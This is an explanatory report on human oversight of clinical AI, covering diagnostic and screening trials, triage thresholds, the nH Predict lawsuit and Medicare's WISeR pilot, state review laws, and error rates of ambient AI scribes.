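If a tool is more accurate than the professional who checks it, their changes may do more harm than good. This argument has become stronger as language models have improved. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

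GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later models have done even better. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* describes an April 2026 study of OpenAI's o1 series, which newer models have also replaced. The o1 series outperformed doctors on tasks that included assessing new emergency patients and planning their care.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a narrower kind of AI, Google's breast screening system, on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The AI identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it within about three years, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and was only slightly worse at correctly identifying women without cancer.

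Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) showed in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that human review can remove most of the advantage of using AI. In NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate if they disagree. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, replaced the second reader with Google's AI for historical images from about 45,600 women and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. Before arbitration, a human and the AI together flagged 65.4% of the women with cancer, compared with 55.7% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged the woman for recall.

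Opponents of routine review can therefore argue that it takes up staff time, gives a false sense of safety and sometimes removes the benefit of the AI. They only need to claim that professionals' time would do more good elsewhere, for instance on cases where the AI is uncertain or on patients waiting to be seen.

### What the accuracy tests leave out

In the breast-screening study, arbitration in the AI group meant that about 117 fewer women with cancer were recalled, but it also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a needless recall, or roughly 33 for every cancer missed. The formula counts both kinds of error equally, so by that measure arbitration was a great success. Someone who thinks finding one cancer early matters more than avoiding 33 needless recalls would disagree.

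Many of the arbitrators' mistakes were also understandable. In 80 of the 93 women, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93, and in 36 of these the AI had not located it correctly. An arbitrator who looked at the spot the AI had marked and found nothing there had a fair reason to overrule it, even though the woman did have cancer.

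The language-model tests leave out much of a doctor's work. In a written case, someone has already collected and selected the facts, but a real patient may not mention the important symptom unless the doctor asks the right question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. Thomas Buckley, a lead author of the o1 study, told TechTarget that AI is still "very far from completely reproducing" a doctor's reasoning, partly because it cannot do a physical examination. He sees the results as a reason to fund clinical trials.

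A tool can also perform worse in use than in tests. American hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction model from the software company Epic before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Google's mammography system needed new thresholds when the NHS tried it on current patients, because their data differed from the earlier test data.

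The sepsis example also shows a weakness of case-by-case review. Thousands of clinicians saw the model's alerts and could ignore them, but this did not reveal how poorly the model performed, because nobody can estimate a miss rate by seeing one patient at a time. Hospitals need someone to compare the tool's results with outcomes across many patients, whether or not a clinician also approves each result.

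### Trials in real care

The largest recent test of a language model in ordinary care took place in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). It reversed the usual roles by checking the officers' notes in the background. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home.

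An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used it. In the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant.

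Better decisions may not have changed the outcomes much because most of these patients were going to recover anyway. Failure rates of about 2% left little room for improvement, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treatment for conditions such as high blood pressure. Still, the trial shows that a higher score for clinical decisions does not guarantee healthier patients, which is a reason for caution about the o1 results too.

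An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, called red alerts, and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Some clinicians may have known something about the patient that was not in the notes, but this probably doesn't explain most of the other 716.

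In the planted-error experiments, doctors accepted too much bad advice, while in Kenya clinicians seem to have rejected or diluted a lot of good advice. These findings can both be true, because people's response to advice depends on how the tool presents it, how much time they have and whether they have already made up their minds. The Kenyan clinicians had written down a plan before the alert appeared, and following the alert meant changing that plan in the middle of an 11-minute consultation. A hospital that wants to know *c* and *f* for its own staff will have to measure them.

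Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This idea has not been tested directly, but it fits the results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

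MASAI also measured how many cancers appeared between screening rounds, to check whether radiologists using AI were missing more of the dangerous cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Clinicians remained responsible for the final decisions throughout. MASAI therefore supports giving professionals less to read, but it did not test screening in which nobody reads the images.

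## May AI decide who is seen first, or who is refused care?

AI may help decide who is seen first in most health services, as long as staff can step in. The law is stricter about refusals, at least in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, requires a clinician to review a refusal made on medical grounds, and so do states such as California and Arizona. But a long wait can have the same effect as a refusal, since a patient with severe back pain who waits three months for an answer goes without treatment for those months.

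### From symptoms to a place in the queue

A triage tool takes in facts about each patient, such as age, symptoms, vital signs and earlier illnesses. A model built from past patients' records turns these into a risk score, such as the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. A threshold turns the score into a category such as "urgent", which determines the patient's place in the queue.

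The outcome a model predicts matters as much as its accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A nurse checking one score at a time would have had little chance of noticing this.

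Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 referrals a week, 50 of them truly urgent, and has 120 urgent appointments. The figures in the table are invented. The last column is based on the clinic booking patients marked urgent in order of arrival.

| Threshold (score out of 100) | Patients marked urgent | Truly urgent patients marked | Truly urgent patients missed | Truly urgent patients seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
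| 30 | 400 | 48 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 200 | 44 | 6 | 26 |
| 70 | 100 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| 85 | 40 | 22 | 28 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 flags nine more urgent patients, but also 91 more people who could have waited. Now 200 people compete for 120 appointments and only 60% get one in time, so the more cautious threshold reduces the number of urgent patients the clinic sees promptly from 35 to 26.

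The clinic could avoid some of this by booking patients in order of score. The 120 patients with the highest scores would then get the appointments wherever the threshold was set, so the actual cutoff would depend on the number of appointments.

Whoever sets the threshold for marking a referral urgent has to decide whether finding one more urgent patient is worth about ten extra urgent appointments, and whether to pay for them. A manager, a committee or the software's vendor makes this judgement about money and acceptable risk before any clinician sees a patient. If nobody at the clinic has discussed the threshold, the clinic is in effect adopting the vendor's default setting as its policy. The nurse who reviews a referral can move that patient up the queue, but she has no say over how many others the threshold misses.

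### Why the bottom of the queue is hard to oversee

Staff soon see the patients a tool ranks high, so a doctor notices within minutes if one of them is well. An urgent patient with a low score looks like everyone else in the queue, and staff might not open the file until the patient gets worse. Clinicians therefore see most of the tool's false alarms but few of its misses, so a tool that misses too many urgent patients can seem merely overcautious.

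Checking a sample of low scores helps, but it finds few errors. With the threshold at 70, the clinic has 900 unmarked patients, 15 of them urgent. If a nurse reads 100 of these files at random, she will find one or two urgent patients on average. If she instead reads the 100 files with scores between 50 and 70, she will find nine, but she will miss the six whose scores were most wrong, such as an old man having a heart attack who reported only tiredness. A clinic needs both kinds of checking, and it has to do them early enough to move an urgent patient's appointment forward.

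It also needs to find out what later happened to people with low scores, for instance how many ended up in hospital. Even this evidence can mislead, because a patient's place in the queue affects the outcome. A patient with a high score who gets prompt treatment may never become seriously ill, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

### What do tests of triage tools show?

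Recent studies offer more evidence about speed than about missed patients. At Groves Medical Centre, a family practice in south-west London, software called Smart Triage sorts patients' online requests and offers them appointments. A 2025 evaluation for a regional NHS innovation body reported that the wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3, and that the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement. The improvement is large, but it comes from one practice that reorganised its whole booking system at the same time. These figures also do not show how many people got a later appointment than they needed.

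The evidence from emergency departments is somewhat better. Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared about 177,000 visits to three American departments before and after triage nurses began to see an AI recommendation. Afterwards, the nurses were better at identifying patients who would need critical care, and patients moved through the departments faster. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the tool. Still, the study measured what nurses did with the advice, which is more useful than testing the software alone.

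Chatbots that advise patients directly have done worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases and found that it recommended too low a level of urgency in 52% of the emergencies. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people choose between options such as staying at home, seeing a family doctor and calling an ambulance. On their own, the language models chose correctly in about 56% of cases. Nearly 1,300 members of the public who used them chose correctly less than 45% of the time, no better than a group without the chatbots. Users often left out important facts. The models in that study are now old, but newer models also cannot consider symptoms that users don't mention.

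Epic's sepsis alert is the standard warning against trusting a vendor's figures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals used the alert to decide which patients needed attention first. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan, it missed two-thirds of cases despite raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but added to an already long list of alerts.

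The underlying problem was that the model ranked patients poorly. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking, while Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not already treated in good time. These figures describe the old version of the model, which Epic later changed so that hospitals could train it on their own patients.

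### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI is the best evidence that AI triage can safely reduce human workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its results on later cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers recruited women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group.

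In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the AI group, software first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

If one radiologist read every examination, the trial's 44% cut in reading means that a second radiologist read about 12% of them.

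The researchers first checked whether the change was safe after 80,033 women had joined the trial. Sánchez reports that radiologists had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance but grew in the full trial. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

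The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. The researchers decided in advance that the AI group's rate must be no more than 20% higher than the comparison group's. They estimated that it was 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI narrowly met the standard, because the top of that range was just below the 20% limit.

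News reports sometimes claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial's results are also consistent with no reduction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger tumours (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

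Screening with AI also found 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, while both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. If AI finds slow cancers that would never have caused trouble, the share of cancers found rises even though no woman is better off. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks this is not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small cancers are harmless. Only longer follow-up could show whether AI prevents deaths.

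In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at the images of every woman with a low score, which avoided the main problem of triage. This safeguard seems to matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested the version used in MASAI and a newer one on past images. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half were in the lower-scoring group.

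The same study shows why a threshold needs checking after every update. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This was an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer had quite the same meaning.

### How a forecast becomes a refusal

A prediction of how long a patient will need care can influence when an insurer stops paying for rehabilitation. Suppose an 84-year-old woman goes to a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Software compares her age, diagnosis, mobility and home situation with those of earlier patients and predicts a stay of 17 days. Staff can use the prediction to plan her return home. The insurer can use it to schedule a review of her case for day 17, or it can stop paying that day.

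Stopping payment on that basis would be a mistake even if the forecast were excellent. If 17 days is the median stay for similar patients, about half of them stayed longer. A forecast based on those patients does not show whether this woman can climb her stairs.

The lawsuit over nH Predict is about whether UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, used forecasts in this way. Its customers had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Former patients and their families allege that the company used nH Predict to override their doctors and end payment for care in nursing facilities. According to a report by the news site STAT, described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Even if the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee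 who let one patient stay longer would have had to shorten another's stay to meet it.

The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The complaint claims that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, out of 10,000 refusals, 20 people would appeal and at least 18 would win, and nobody would examine the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not the tool's error rate. But the small number of appeals is not evidence that the refusals are sound, either.

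So far the case has established little. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the state-law claims. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on the plan documents, in which the company stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients are therefore relying on a promise in their contracts, and the case may not decide whether a patient without such a promise has a right to a human decision.

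In the same order, the court required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how it rewarded staff, and what its internal AI review board did. The company did not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a Senate report that the company's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. The increase fits the allegation, but a change in company policy could have caused it without the software. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions.

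In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that one measure of the damage is the amount customers overpaid for their insurance. This would let customers claim compensation for a service they paid for but did not get, without proving that each refusal was medically wrong. The lawyers have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the court expects it to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

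### What must the reviewing clinician do?

Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms, but federal rules require them to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care in a nursing facility. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the conditions for coverage. So the woman with the broken hip could lose her coverage on day 17 only if her condition that day justified it.

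Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has seldom required prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for certain procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies check the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

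CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that technology alone cannot refuse a request and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the purpose of this review is "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". This wording allows a clinician to confirm a conclusion that the software has already reached, and neither document requires her to form a view before seeing it. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect automation bias, especially among reviewers with heavy workloads.

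California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. It does little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state rules on those plans.

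Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight explains in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a claims-software company, that the law requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from software, a junior colleague or any other source.

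The word "individually" addresses a known abuse. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals for more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

| Rule | Who reviews a refusal | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Judge the individual case before the refusal, and have the patient's condition reassessed before care in a facility ends |
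| WISeR | A licensed clinician with relevant expertise | Confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria |
| California | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Decide after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the history and the circumstances |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Review each refusal and judge it independently |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for the review. Arizona's is the hardest to satisfy with a signature alone, because it requires the reviewer's own judgement and not just her approval. But an investigator would still need evidence of how she reached that judgement, such as written reasons that refer to facts in the patient's file.

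### WISeR's first year

WISeR, a Medicare pilot, pays its contractors a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse requests. CMS's actuary warned that this gave them an incentive to deny as many claims as possible, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot.

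CMS has some safeguards. A contractor earns nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, gets paid only once per patient for a given procedure, and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor. But the ordinary financial penalty seems small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records on the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. If every refusal pays the same, a contractor can make up for a 10% cut by refusing about 11% more requests.

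Appeals are a weak check on this incentive. DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. Many doctors and patients will not risk an expensive procedure that Medicare has already declined to cover. They can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to speak to one of the contractor's clinicians, but if they give up, the refusal stands and the contractor keeps its fee.

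Many of the first complaints concerned delay. CMS wants answers within three days. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes letters from CMS challenging four of the six contractors. One had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and another had sent no decision letters. Contractors blamed a rushed start. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

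These records cover only the first few months and do not show that AI caused the delays. Some of the problems were ordinary, such as a website that did not work. Still, in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu quotes Washington doctors who describe patients waiting in pain for injections that they could previously have scheduled at once.

The pilot has reduced the number of procedures. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country from January to June. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other procedures by 19.5% from their earlier levels. One of the researchers said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop could reflect correct refusals, wrong refusals, patients still waiting for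 a decision and doctors no longer requesting approval, and a count of procedures does not show how much each contributed.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, decided in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against considering a repeal, but a House committee has approved a spending bill that would cut off the pilot's funding. The temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on 11 December.

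### May software approve but not refuse?

WISeR and the state laws all leave room for a rule under which AI may approve care but only a clinician may refuse it. CMS says it wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. The head of Humata Health, one of the contractors, told Bloomberg Government that its computers can approve care but never refuse it (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*).

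There is a good case for this rule. A wrong approval usually costs the payer some money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain and perhaps too ill to challenge it. Patients who get what their doctor asked for rarely need the decision explained. Automatic approvals also leave clinicians more time for doubtful requests.

Approval can also harm patients, though. CMS defends WISeR partly on the ground that unnecessary procedures expose patients to bleeding and infection. Under the asymmetric rule, software could approve an operation that a patient does not need, with no reviewer who might have stopped it. The treating doctor still has to judge whether the operation is right, so this risk does not justify rejecting the rule, but it does suggest that clinicians should keep reviewing approvals of the riskiest procedures.

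A bigger difficulty is that software which can only approve requests still determines which ones are not approved. Clinicians receive those requests after the software has assessed them as inadequate. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the figure rose to 84% after physician review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. So 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first were later approved. This is reassuring, because the physicians evidently did not just confirm the earlier result, but those 22 patients had to wait for an approval that they were going to get anyway. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that the Texas contractor says it never uses its technology to deny care, which can be true even if patients have to wait for approval.

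Delay can have the same effect as refusal, even when software refuses no one and a clinician properly reviews every refusal. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each week and software approves 620 immediately. If the remaining 380 take a clinician 15 minutes each, they need 95 hours of work. A company that pays for only 80 hours can review 320 of them, so the backlog grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks, 600 patients are waiting, and some will have given up.

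Whether a company gains from the delay depends on how it is paid. Under CMS's published method, a WISeR contractor is paid for refusing a request but not for leaving it unanswered, so its backlogs look more like poor preparation than strategy. A Medicare Advantage insurer pays for care out of a fixed income, so it keeps the money while the patient waits.

California's ban on delay by software only partly addresses this, because the delay in the example comes from staffing. A deadline would work better if missing it had a consequence for the payer, most simply that the request counts as approved. WISeR has unintentionally shown that automatic approval is feasible. Before the launch, the Ohio contractor Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready, according to EFF. A company short of reviewers might refuse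 everything the day before the deadline, so such a rule would also need Arizona's duty of individual review and an appeal that a patient can use before treatment.

Regulators also have to choose the right measure of waiting time. When software approves 62% of requests instantly, the median wait is zero even if everyone else waits a month. On 2 December 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the health department set time limits for Medicare Advantage decisions, as News India Times reports in *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access For Seniors* (2026). The bill now goes to the Senate. If it becomes law, the department should ask insurers to report waiting times separately for requests that software did not approve.

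## When does drafting the record become making the judgement?

Software that drafts a record makes a judgement when it adds a conclusion the professional had not reached or leaves out a fact that would have changed someone's decision. A reviewer can see an added conclusion and question it, but she can catch a missing fact only if she remembers it.

### From speech to signed note

An ambient scribe first transcribes the conversation. This step takes little judgement, but its errors can be serious and are hard to catch when the patient speaks through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that, in simulated consultations, one product carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot notice these errors.

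Next, a language model selects what to keep. It might reduce a consultation of 1,500 words to a note of 150, discarding most of what people said. Transcription only has to be faithful to the speech, but *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, points out that deciding what a record can safely omit requires judgement. The model makes that decision before the doctor sees anything.

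The model then summarises what it has kept, usually in medical language. Changing "I get puffed on the stairs" to "breathless on exertion" is harmless. But NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis, so "my sister wondered if it was asthma" could become "asthma".

Some products also suggest a plan or clinical codes (standard labels for conditions and treatments). Finding the code for asthma after the doctor has said "asthma" is clerical work, but inferring asthma from a wheeze and an old inhaler is diagnosis.

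Finally, the doctor reviews the draft and signs it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a scribe that fills in everything from the history to the assessment and plan. The note also includes a line attesting that a clinician reviewed it. If such a line is part of the template, it will appear whether or not anyone read the note.

### One consultation written up twice

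Suppose a 58-year-old man has had a dry cough for two months. The left-hand column shows what happened at his appointment, and the other columns show two notes a scribe could write about it.

| In the room | Transcript summary | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| He describes the cough and says he takes ramipril for his blood pressure | "Dry cough for two months. Takes ramipril." | "Cough likely due to ramipril. Change to losartan." |
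| He says he stopped smoking five years ago | "Stopped smoking five years ago." | (nothing) |
| He has lost weight, "but I've been trying to" | "Reports weight loss, says he has been trying." | "Intentional weight loss. No warning signs of cancer." |
| The doctor listens to his chest and says it sounds clear | "Chest clear." | "Chest clear." |
| She says he should have a chest X-ray | "Chest X-ray planned." | "Routine chest X-ray. Review in six weeks." |

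The doctor must have independently decided several things in the last column: what causes the cough, whether to change the drug, what the weight loss means, whether there are warning signs, how urgent the X-ray is and when to see him again. "Chest clear" is also a judgement, but she made it with her stethoscope and said it aloud, so the scribe only wrote it down.

These sentences also support one another. NICE advises an X-ray within two weeks for people aged 40 or over who have ever smoked and have an unexplained cough. Ramipril can cause a dry cough, so the first sentence seems to explain his cough and makes a routine X-ray look reasonable. Leaving out his smoking history removes the best reason to doubt this. The transcript summary would have the same defect if it left out the smoking, even though it contains no diagnosis.

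If the doctor had said during the appointment that she suspected ramipril, the same sentence would record her own judgement. A reader cannot tell from the note alone who made the judgement, but often can from the transcript, because a conclusion that nobody spoke must have come from the software. A scribe could highlight such sentences or leave them out. If it left them out, a doctor who had silently reached the same conclusion would have to type it herself, which takes a few seconds.

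### How often are the drafts wrong?

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 draft notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, or 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. Many of the failures concerned allergies or medicines. Two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations, and a treatment that a clinician had explicitly retracted was recorded as given. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and having one would have prevented some errors.

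The "one in three" figure depends heavily on the standard for counting an error. AI models did most of the checking, and the researchers told them to reject any alleged error that they could defensibly explain away. When the researchers varied the standard, the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians, one of them an author, upheld 32 of 33 errors that had passed the strict check, so these were probably real. But the author also examined nine rejected errors and thought all of them were real, so the strict count misses some.

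The same problem affects estimates of omissions. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in four earlier audits but only 23.1% in this one. The results are closer when researchers count notes with omissions instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which doctors rated 356 of their own drafts. The doctors could not report an omitted fact they had forgotten, so the 18% may be too low.

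A low error rate per sentence can still produce many faulty notes. In the largest sentence-by-sentence check, Asgari and colleagues found invented information in 1.47% of sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of these inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%.

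Doctors' own notes contain errors too, though two comparisons suggest that AI scribes do worse. One scribe company found unsupported statements in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. In a comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers, blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every measure.

Faulty scribes have gained official approval. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the tests that 20 scribes had passed to get onto the province's approved list, and found that 60% of them had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026), the auditor also found that 17 missed key details about mental health and nine invented information. The vendors had produced these notes offline and could have run the recordings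 several times, so the scribes may perform worse in ordinary use.

The auditor recommended that the software make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would at least remind them to review it, but a doctor can click a box without reading the note.

### What do clinicians change?

Clinicians mostly shorten and reorganise the drafts, according to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), although some may accept them almost unchanged. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replace a passage, they add expressions of uncertainty more often than they remove them. Such an edit might change "has asthma" to "possible asthma". Drafts may therefore often sound more certain than the clinician was.

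The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed a note. A doctor can rewrite half of it for style and miss a wrong dose, or change one word that matters. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case in which a scan summary said "null demyelination", meaning the patient did not have this kind of nerve damage, but an AI tool recorded demyelination. Restoring the word "null" would have corrected the record. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) addresses the measurement problem by splitting clinicians' changes into the smallest edits that serve a single purpose, then grouping them by purpose.

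Editing also does not necessarily improve care. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited notes from an AI system that had interviewed patients, but independent raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. The drafts may already have been good, or the ratings may have been too crude to detect a difference.

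### How much time does a scribe save?

Randomised trials show that AI scribes save doctors a small amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Writing time fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the usual methods, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that writing time fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds without a scribe, a difference of 23 seconds. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved per use may be larger. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

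A smaller trial randomised 66 clinicians to start using an AI scribe at different times (UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, but Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* gives 30 minutes.

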